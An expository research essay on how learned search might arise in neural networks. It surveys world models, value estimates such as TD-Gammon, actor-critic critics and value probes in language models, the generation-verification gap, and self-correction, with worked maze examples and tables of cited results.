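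*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal to the assumption that it performs well on average. The agent's choices still reveal what each action would lead to. They don't in general reveal what would have happened on a particular past occasion had the agent acted differently, but a search doesn't need that. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its goals never test.

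Even an agent with a single goal has some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the amount at n log m bits for an optimal policy with n states and m actions, but does not specify what form the information takes. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, the same number needed to write down the policy. Value estimates can reveal more. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which Q-values for many goals determine the environment's dynamics, and shows that the recovered model can handle new reward functions without further training. An agent may therefore have information useful for planning but no procedure that uses it.

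### Looking for a model inside the network

A search needs a model that the agent's own computation can use. Testing for one is harder because researchers use "world model" to mean many different things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes. Li and colleagues use it to mean a representation of the current state of the world, and propose several tests.

One test for a world model is whether a simple function, such as a linear one, can read the state from the network's internal activity. Researchers have done this with the positions of the pieces in the board game Othello. An equally simple function must also fail to read the state from the input, because otherwise the network may only be passing on what was already there. For example, a linear calculation on counts of which words occur together already recovers some facts about geography and society. Researchers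 can also alter the representation to see whether the network's output changes. This is worth doing because a network may contain a representation without relying on it much. For example, one network had a neuron that tracked opinions in Amazon reviews, but a later paper questioned how much the network relied on it for prediction.

Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could therefore pass their tests by tracking an Othello board even if it could not predict the board after a different move. The method of Richens and colleagues recovers the effects of actions but does not show whether the network represents them.

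### What a search would still need

If the maze agent always goes left, a predictor could learn that the left corridor follows the junction. Its predictions would always be correct, but they would not help the agent choose, because the predictor would have learned nothing about the right corridor. Search requires predictions that depend on the action, including actions the agent does not usually take. The predictors in MR.Q, Dreamer and the experiments by Freeman and colleagues take an action as an input. A language model has no separate input for actions, though it can continue a text that describes one.

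A model that receives actions as input may still predict their effects inaccurately. The grid-world predictor received moves in all directions but learned to predict only two of them well. Such gaps are a particular problem for search, which evaluates unfamiliar actions and may choose one whose outcome the model wrongly predicts to be good. Exploration reduces the problem. MR.Q adds random noise to its actions during training, and the curious agents of Keller and colleagues seek out situations that they have rarely encountered or that their models predict badly.

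A search that looks more than one step ahead must also feed the model's predictions back into it, so errors build up. If each step is right 95% of the time and later steps never correct a mistake, a ten-step prediction is right only about 60% of the time. In a car-racing game, one predictor that Freeman and colleagues trained went many steps without receiving a real frame and predicted a bend that did not exist. The next real frame corrected the prediction. Chang and colleagues cite this build-up as one reason planning agents often look only three steps ahead.

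Training can improve a model's ability to predict from its own earlier predictions even if the agent never searches. Freeman and colleagues' agents needed this ability whenever they missed several frames in a row, and on Atari MR.Q scored higher when it learned to predict several steps instead of one. Dreamer depends on this ability most, because its policy learns from long imagined sequences of its own actions. Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an earlier agent that learned a similar world model and used it to search before every move. The same sort of predictor can thus support either imagined practice or search, but engineers wrote PlaNet's search procedure themselves.

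## Value estimates that guide action or learning without lookahead

An evaluator can also develop before anything searches with it, as long as training has some way to correct its estimates. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate using the next one. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It is positive if the step went better than the agent had estimated and negative if it went worse. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player learned this way.

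Suppose the maze agent repeatedly walks the last two squares of the left corridor, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and both estimates starting at 0. On the first run, the step between the squares produces no error, because both estimates are 0. The step out of the maze earns a reward of 1, so the error is 1 and the estimate for the last square rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step between the squares produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for the earlier square rises to 0.225.

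| After run | Estimate for the earlier square | Estimate for the last square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.9 | 1 |

The estimates improve even though the agent always takes the same route and never compares it with another. An evaluator can therefore learn without a world model or a selection loop. Whether this helps the agent depends on which other components can use the estimates.

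### Choosing the action with the highest value

Q-learning applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent doesn't have to predict s′, because it has just arrived there. Since choosing the action with the highest Q takes no world model either, the agent can do without one altogether. An agent with only V and no model could try every move and look at the result, but only if it can take moves back, and the maze agent cannot climb out of the trapdoor.

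DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, uses a neural network to estimate Q in Atari video games. The network receives recent frames and outputs one estimate for each joystick action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration, and never predicts the next frame. DQN shows that an evaluator can be useful without a world model, although the agent still relies on a very simple selection loop, written by programmers, to pick the highest estimate.

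### TD-Gammon

In a board game, V is enough to choose a move because the rules determine which position each move produces. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that chose moves this way. After each dice roll, a neural network scored the position each legal move would produce, and the program played the move with the best score. The network started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. Its learning rule, TD(λ), also uses each error to correct the estimates for earlier positions, shrinking the correction by a factor of λ for each step back.

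The evaluator was useful early in training, long before it became strong. In the first few thousand games, it learned simple principles, such as hitting the opponent's checkers and not leaving its own exposed. A linear function of the board can express these principles by giving each feature a fixed value, regardless of the rest of the position. Tesauro found that this linear function already played better than a typical human beginner. The network learned ideas that depend on context after tens of thousands of games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features.

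Backgammon may be an unusually easy case. The dice expose the network to varied positions and help ensure that even random play eventually finishes a game and produces a reward. Tesauro expected a linear function to be less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, and thought such a function might play worse than a beginner.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although its candidate moves frequently differed in value by only about a hundredth. It still chose well because the candidate positions were so similar that the network made nearly the same error on all of them, and the errors cancelled in the comparison. An evaluator can therefore rank similar options correctly even when its absolute estimates are poor.

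Later versions looked further ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.0, which also considered the opponent's replies, lost 7 points over 38 games, but it had also trained for much longer. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin compared ways of choosing moves with the same network on about 800 test positions. One was the truncated rollout, which repeatedly simulates a few steps from each candidate position and averages the network's estimates of the final positions.

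| How the move was chosen | Average loss per move, in points |
|---|---|
| Scoring the positions after its own moves | 0.0120 |
| Two-ply search | 0.00843 |
| Truncated rollouts, 18 seconds per move | 0.00269 |
| Truncated rollouts, 65 seconds per move | 0.00181 |
| World's best human players (estimate) | 0.005 to 0.006 |

Tesauro and Galperin describe the first row as having no lookahead, although the program uses the rules to look one move ahead. They also warn that the same network generated the data for grading the moves, which may make the rollouts look better than they are. But thorough rollouts also cut the loss of a much smaller network from 0.0152 to 0.00318. Even a player that moved at random cut its loss from 0.330 to 0.131 when it chose each move by playing games out to the end with random moves. That player had a perfect model of the game and a selection loop but no learned evaluator,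 so search does not require a learned evaluator either.

*Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) describes the network's judgement without lookahead as rivalling that of human experts. The evaluator was already useful before search was added.

### The critic in actor-critic training

An evaluator can help an agent learn even if the agent never uses it to choose actions. In actor-critic training, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function trained alongside it. Training makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower.

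Suppose the maze agent's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of going left instead of right, and the odds are currently even. Going left returns 0.81 and going right returns about 0.66. Without a critic, a common learning rule shifts the parameter towards whichever action the agent took, here by half the return. A left turn raises it by 0.405 and a right turn lowers it by 0.328. The average change is 0.038 towards going left, the better action, but a few right turns in a row would make the agent favour going right.

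A critic would estimate the value of the junction at 0.73, the average of the two returns. A left turn does 0.077 better than this and a right turn 0.077 worse, and either one pushes the parameter up by 0.038. The critic leaves the average update unchanged and here removes all the noise. In realistic tasks it removes only some of the noise, because returns also vary for reasons the critic cannot predict.

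The critic is a clear counterexample to the joint-requirement claim, because it speeds up learning without a world model and without requiring the policy to compare options. It is no longer needed once training ends, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru, 2023) argues against discarding it. The paper keeps the critic from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common actor-critic method for language models, and uses it to guide a tree search as the model generates text.

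A critic that helps with learning may still be a poor guide for search. *TPPO* (2026) tested whether a standard critic could tell if a language model's chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a response. It was right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Such a critic could still reduce noise in training by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, but search needs it to compare continuations of the same answer. TD-Gammon's network, by contrast, estimated absolute values poorly but compared positions well.

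Optimising against a critic can also expose its errors. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic from a PPO run on mathematical reasoning and used its calibrated estimates as the only reward for further training. The model at first did better than one trained by PPO with real feedback, then lost the gain.

Many developers of language models now do without a critic. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that simpler methods perform competitively with much less memory. These methods sample several answers to the same question and use the average reward as the baseline, so a critic is useful but replaceable. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) suggests another reason to drop the separate network: the language model already contains much of the information. The paper trains a probe, a small model that reads the language model's internal activity, to predict the expected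 reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline.

### Value estimates inside language models

Engineers built an evaluator into DQN, TD-Gammon and PPO. It would matter more for learned search if networks developed one on their own. Research on language models bears on three separate claims: that value information can be decoded from a network, that the network uses this information, and that the network uses it to compare alternatives. Learned search would need the network to make such comparisons.

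A capable policy contains some value information by necessity, at least in an idealised case that Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use to motivate their experiments. If a policy is optimal apart from a controlled amount of randomness, then

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ,

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and τ sets the randomness. With τ = 0.1, the maze agent would go left about 4.5 times as often as right. But if both routes became worse by the same amount, these odds would stay the same. The policy's choices reveal differences between Q-values but not whether the situation as a whole is promising, so a network that represents V has information beyond what its next choice requires.

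Xu and colleagues looked for V in the hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer. They trained a probe on one layer with temporal-difference learning, using a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then they removed numbers from the probe's input, starting with those it weighted least. Its predictions barely worsened when under 1% of the numbers remained.

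The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Before any of the answer was written, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and it beat the probe on both benchmarks for the smallest model. At the end of the answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

Some of this information seems to come from learning to predict text. Xu and colleagues took the top 1% of coordinates in a model before and after reinforcement learning. Of the coordinates in either set, about 28% were in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

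Decoding can be less reliable in longer and messier tasks. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe scored only 0.64 on one task when the model reasoned at length, though a non-linear probe recovered some of the loss, scoring 0.76. *PAIR* (2026) reports that simple probes fail in multi-turn tasks when the earlier text contains errors. Search would often have to evaluate such flawed partial attempts.

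### Whether the network uses the estimates

Xu and colleagues tested whether a seven-billion-parameter model uses the top 1% of coordinates in a layer by setting them to zero. They did this separately for layers 2 to 5 and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Top 1% for predicting success | 20.3% |
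| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% for predicting the next token | 76.4% |

The damage varied from 38 percentage points in layer 2 to 74 in layer 5. In layer 2, the same intervention cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one benchmark and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

Xu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. They don't know whether probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same coordinates. The selected coordinates also overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and removing those might disrupt the network regardless of what they represent. In layer 2, zeroing several known kinds of unusually influential components lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation but doesn't rule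 it out. The comparison with factual recall is also weakened by the fact that a mathematical solution requires many correct steps in a row, so general damage would hurt it more than a short factual answer.

Smaller changes to a network's activity give better evidence of what a signal does. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) wrote conversations in which a language model had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They subtracted the model's average activity before it satisfied the rule from its average activity afterwards. This gave a direction in the hidden state that also tracked the model's confidence on mathematics problems. Activity along this direction dropped just before the model backtracked with a word such as "Wait". Raising the activity made backtracking rarer, and lowering it made backtracking more common.

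A model can use a value estimate without search to decide whether to continue with its current approach. It can carry on while the approach seems to be working and change course when it does not, without comparing the approach with a specific alternative.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found signs of the temporal difference (TD) learning rule in Llama 3 70B. The model played a game of two successive left-or-right choices, with a reward only after the second. Its choices fitted Q-learning better than a rule that ignored future rewards. One internal feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, and switching it off made the model play worse. Llama had been trained only to predict text, not to compute TD errors.

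### Whether the network compares alternatives

Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict TD errors, and found that a small set of coordinates was enough. They call these coordinates "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that signal similar errors. To train the probe, they split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at each boundary by having the model finish the solution several times. The probe learned to predict the change from one boundary to the next. They trained and evaluated the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, and its predictions were weaker when the researchers included smaller changes.

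They then used this probe to guide a search. At each paragraph boundary, the model wrote four candidates, the probe scored them, and a separate program compared the scores and kept the best candidate. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model whether each candidate was correct. The gain over random choice is the fairest measure of the probe's contribution, though the researchers used the layer where the probe worked best. The experiment shows that a language model can contain a signal good enough to guide a search before any search is added.

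The signal that Jiang and colleagues found does not appear to guide the model's choice between options. When they raised the signal on one of several options in the user's message, the model did not pick that option more often. They interpret it as confidence in what the model is currently doing, not as a measure of how desirable each option is.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing that a model compares options in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which it chose to complete, and found a direction in its hidden state that predicted these preferences. In Gemma-3-27B, they strengthened this direction on the text of the first task and weakened it on the text of the second. This raised the probability of choosing the first task to about 0.99, and reversing the intervention lowered it to about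 0.01. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

The model's choice between the two tasks therefore depends on a signal it carries for each. This is good evidence that a language model can use evaluations to compare alternatives it is given. In a learned search, the network would also have to generate the alternatives itself and base its evaluations on what it predicts each one would lead to.

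## When models judge answers better than they produce them

A network that generates its own alternatives needs an evaluator that can tell the good ones from the bad. Language models are convenient for studying this ability because the same model can write an answer and then, in a separate request, judge whether it is correct. These judgments are part of the model's output, unlike the value signals that probes read from hidden states.

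The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it by having a model write many answers and keep those it rates highly. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

### What selection needs from a verifier

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. A verifier, which is an evaluator that judges correctness, accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. The share of accepted answers that are right is

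pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Subtracting p gives the gap:

p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Selection helps if t is greater than f and does nothing if they are equal. With p = 0.2, three verifiers would do as follows:

| Verifier | t | f | Verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and accurate | 0.9 | 0.05 | 94% | 82% |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.3 | 74% | 43% |
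| Accepts a tenth of answers at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 74% | 20% |

The lenient verifier and the random one are equally accurate, but only the lenient one is useful. When most answers are wrong, a verifier can achieve high accuracy just by rejecting nearly everything.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore compare verifiers by the gap in the formula instead of by the accuracy of their verdicts. They tested the formula on all 144 pairings of 12 models, drawing up to ten answers until the verifier accepted one. It predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

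Selection can raise accuracy even with a weak verifier. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, accuracy rises from 20% to 23%. Once a selection loop exists, each small improvement in the evaluator therefore raises accuracy a little.

But drawing more answers cannot make up for a verifier's mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then checked the passing programs with a much larger set. The passing programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The risk is greater on hard problems because they need more attempts, and each wrong attempt might pass by mistake. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right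 falls from 82% when the model answers correctly 20% of the time to 15% when it does so 1% of the time.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A language model can learn from ordinary text to verify new facts, before anything uses its verdicts for selection. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this with 150 invented facts, such as Hoibalbali curing Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The training text contained no questions or verdicts. They then asked the models to supply the missing answers and to judge true and false candidates.

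All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, they judged answers with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers themselves. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in one of the smaller models. The training loss could fall steadily without showing when the gap opened or closed.

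The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to verify them declined more gradually and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

In another test, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old. The training sentences had included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A maze agent with this fault would propose the route to a new exit but still approve the route to the old, closed one.

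GPT 5.4, a much larger model, was also better at verifying answers than producing them. It correctly gave the final score of about half of the basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. According to the formula, selection at these rates would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. However, the researchers made up the false scores, and the model might find its own mistakes harder to reject.

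Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual gaps from computational and aesthetic ones. A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding it, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great writing and being able to produce it, and it is hard to measure because there is no objective standard.

The experiment shows that an instruction-trained model can learn to judge new facts from plain statements of them before it can produce the answers itself. Because developers had already trained these models to follow instructions, it does not show that the ability to judge comes from text prediction alone. Recognising facts is also weak evidence that a model can judge plans. To verify that Hoibalbali cures the disease, a model only needs to have linked two names that appeared together in its training text. A plan is usually new, so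 the model would have to work out its consequences before judging it.

### How the gap varies with task and scale

Song and colleagues measured the gap on several tasks, using models trained only to predict text. They drew 128 answers per question and had the same model judge each one. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen-2, with gaps in percentage points.

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
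|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished sudoku is far easier than solving one, and the puzzles were only four by four, but only the largest models gained from selection. Song and colleagues suggest that checking still takes some reasoning, and that smaller models had probably seen few examples of sudoku checking in their training text.

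The trivia results seem to contradict the experiments with invented facts. Davidson and colleagues reply that a factual gap exists only while a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it. If a model has learned some facts thoroughly and has hardly seen the rest, its average gap could be close to zero. Another likely reason is that Song and colleagues tested the models on their own answers. A model that has learned a false answer may produce it and judge it correct, yet still recognise the true answer when someone else supplies it.

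The smallest models could solve some mathematics problems, but almost no verification method gave them a positive gap. When larger models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap (the improvement divided by the room left for it) grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. Using the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct" as the score was less reliable and sometimes gave no gap even in medium-sized models.

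Different methods also catch different mistakes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, selecting answers by the probability of "Correct" gained 5.3 points, and selecting them by a reasoned score gained 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both tests gained 7.7.

Song and colleagues also used different models to generate and verify answers. A larger verifier increased the gap, while a larger generator reduced it because its mistakes were harder to detect. As a policy improves, its evaluator may therefore also have to improve to stay equally useful.

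### Training a model only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in two ways. In generation training, a model earned reward for solving problems. In verification training, it still wrote solutions but earned reward only for correctly judging whether they were right. Half of the solutions it judged in each batch were correct, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

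| Parameters | Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Average tokens per solution | Change in accuracy when judging another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Generation | 20.2% | 1,604 | +0.4 points |
| 1.5 billion | Verification | 21.7% | 1,227 | +16.7 points |
| 3 billion | Generation | 28.5% | 3,273 | −4.6 points |
| 3 billion | Verification | 29.5% | 1,936 | +5.9 points |
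| 7 billion | Generation | 38.9% | 4,458 | +4.4 points |
| 7 billion | Verification | 38.4% | 1,152 | +5.0 points |

Models trained only to verify answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter of the tokens. Training models to solve problems barely improved verification in the smallest model and made it worse in the middle one. But in the largest, it helped almost as much as training to verify did, so the asymmetry may not hold at larger scales.

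An evaluator can improve a policy without a selection loop at run time by sharing a network with it. Learning to judge solutions changes the parameters that the network also uses to write them. In actor-critic training, the critic instead helps by making the policy's learning signal less noisy.

Chen and colleagues think that verification training helps a model detect mistakes as it writes. To test this, they had another model insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the trained models continue the solutions. The model trained on verification reached the right answer much more often than the one trained on generation. So a model may still evaluate its work at run time, within a single line of reasoning, without comparing complete candidates.

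Verification training also made the model's verdicts more useful for selection. The researchers had the 1.5-billion-parameter model solve each problem many times, then compared a plain majority vote with one that also used the model's verdicts on its answers. On MATH500, adding the verdicts lowered the score by 1.2 points after generation training but raised it by 1.2 points after verification training.

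The labels for verification training came from reference answers, so the models relied partly on outside information to improve. Chen and colleagues tested the models only on mathematics and acknowledge that the results may not extend to planning.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Davidson and colleagues say language models often verify more reliably than they generate, while Chen and colleagues describe them as strong at generating but weak at verifying their own answers. Both can be right, partly because accuracy means something different for each ability. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no verdicts right on a balanced test but almost no open questions. A model that solves 10% of problems and judges 60% of answers correctly can therefore seem much better at judging than solving, even when selection would help it little. If it accepts 60% of correct answers (t = 0.6) and 40% of wrong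 ones (f = 0.4), selection would raise its accuracy only from 10% to 14%.

The benefit of verification also depends on whose answers the model judges. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine tasks and found that verification helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from a model in an unrelated family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted its own wrong answers. A model also accepted another model's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar.

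*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models miss errors in their own output that they would point out in someone else's. Adding "Wait" after the error prompted models to correct it, so they already had the ability but were not using it.

Self-verification is the relevant case for learned search, because a single network would both propose and evaluate the candidates. Language models also gain least from judging when they judge their own answers.

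Some models may gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This could explain why Song and colleagues found that self-verification became more useful with scale in older models, while Lu and colleagues found almost no benefit in newer reasoning models. Counting phrases is crude evidence, though, and Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer.

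The benefit of verification also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that it helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that require specialised knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### When checking spoils correct answers

A model can also revise one answer instead of choosing among several. If a share p of its initial answers are correct, and revision fixes a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the correct ones, then revision improves accuracy only when (1 − p)r is greater than ps. A higher p makes this condition harder to meet, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to spoil.

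In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) counted how many answers revision fixed and how many it spoiled on 100 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. After one revision, a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters had fixed 27 of its 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of its 59 correct ones, raising its total from 59 to 74. At the same rates, revision would lower its score if it started with more than about 76% correct. The one-billion-parameter version spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed.

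Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. On logic problems whose solutions are easy to check, the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of all problems. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 12.75% of cases and a correct answer to a wrong one in 13.25%. Only 35% of its initial answers were correct, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers.

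*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests this is because the stronger model had fewer shallow errors left to fix.

### How far a model can improve on its own verdicts

A model's verdicts on its own answers can also be used to train it. Qi and colleagues had models write eight solutions to each knights-and-knaves puzzle and judge each solution 16 times. In the basic version, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. Apart from the puzzles, all the training data came from the model.

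| Training of the four-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Revision in response to its own feedback | 42.2% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Easier puzzles first, with its own verdicts | 44.8% |
| One round with true labels | 46.6% |
| Easier puzzles first, with true labels | 53.3% |

Larger models came closer to the scores reached with true labels. Revision raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when true labels were used. The one-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

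The acceptance rates help explain the difference. Before training, the one-billion-parameter model accepted 32% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The four-billion-parameter model accepted 52% and 42% before training, and 62% and 18% after one round. At p = 0.2, that change would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 24% to 46%. The larger model's verification improved even though training rewarded only its solutions, which is another reason to doubt that the asymmetry Chen and colleagues found is universal. But each pair of rates comes from just 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, so the initial difference between 52% and 42% could be due to chance.

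The improvement came mostly from solutions the model could already find. Three rounds of training raised the four-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, rising from 78.0% to 78.8%.

Song and colleagues also found that repeated self-improvement soon stalls. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts fell as training continued. One possible reason is that the model rejected rare correct answers when judging them, so training made them rarer.

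When a model's only labels are its own judgments, it can't discover mistakes that it consistently approves. An agent that acts in an environment can also be corrected by the results of its actions. If the maze agent overrates a corridor, it can walk down that corridor and find no exit.

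## Where a selection loop could come from

Of the three parts, the selection loop has the weakest case for being useful on its own. A world model can improve because it predicts well, and an evaluator can improve because it speeds up learning, but a procedure for comparing predicted outcomes seems to have no use until there are predicted outcomes to compare.

A selection loop seems more likely to come from parts that are useful on their own if it is divided into smaller operations: hold several candidates, compare them, suppress the worse ones and repeat. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post about looking for search inside neural networks, gives a longer list that includes modifying, merging and splitting candidates. It suggests that researchers may find these steps more easily than a complete search.

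### Uses for each operation without planning

Suppose the maze agent has no world model, only two reflexes. One turns it towards light and the other turns it towards moving air. At a junction they pull in opposite directions, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent followed both, it would walk into the wall, so it has to follow only one. At every step, each reflex reduces the other's strength by half of its own. The strengths fall to 0.35 and 0.2, then to 0.25 and 0.025, and at the third step the weaker reflex reaches zero. This circuit performs all four operations without making any predictions.

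Attention heads compare options and suppress the weaker ones more softly. A head gives each token it can attend to a score s and weights the token in proportion to eˢ. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training doubles the scores, the weights become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Training can therefore move a network from blending its options to nearly choosing one through small changes that each have some effect.

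The same weighting can choose actions. Suppose the maze agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the action's score and β sets how sharply it selects. At β = 0 it chooses at random among left, right and ahead, which are worth 0.81, 0.66 and 0, so its average return is 0.49. With accurate scores, the average rises to 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 10. As β rises from zero, the expected return at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the scores and the true values, so a little selection improves the return even with a crude evaluator, as long as its scores tend to be higher for better actions.

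Majority voting needs no evaluator. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of 20 wrong answers, each with a probability of 3%. Taking the most common of three answers, with ties broken at random, raises accuracy to 49%, and with enough answers it approaches 100%. Voting helps only because the mistakes are spread across many different answers. If one wrong answer came up 45% of the time, taking more votes would make the model choose that answer more often.

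Repetition can help even with a single candidate. *Searching for Search* notes that transformers tend to arrive at a candidate output in their early layers and revise it in later ones. Each revision can reduce the prediction error. Gradient descent also works this way, repeatedly modifying a single set of parameters.

None of these uses is lookahead, because the reflexes compete by strength and the votes by frequency, regardless of what each option would lead to. For a planner to use the same operations, they would have to receive scores for predicted outcomes. That is a smaller change than building a selection loop from scratch, but no experiment described here shows it happening in a network.

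### Where the loop can run

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps a loop could take. Layers also do not normally share parameters, so, as *Searching for Search* points out, a network that needs an evaluator at three depths has to learn it three times.

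A recurrent network applies the same parameters at every step, so one copy of each part can be used throughout the loop. Written reasoning gives a transformer a similar advantage, because each token becomes input for the next forward pass, where the same layers run again with access to the earlier text.

| Where the loop runs | Limit on repeats | What another repeat requires |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The number of layers | Another learned copy of each part |
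| Recurrent steps | The number of steps | No new parts |
| Written reasoning | The length of the text | No new parts, but the last layers can pass results back to the first only as tokens |

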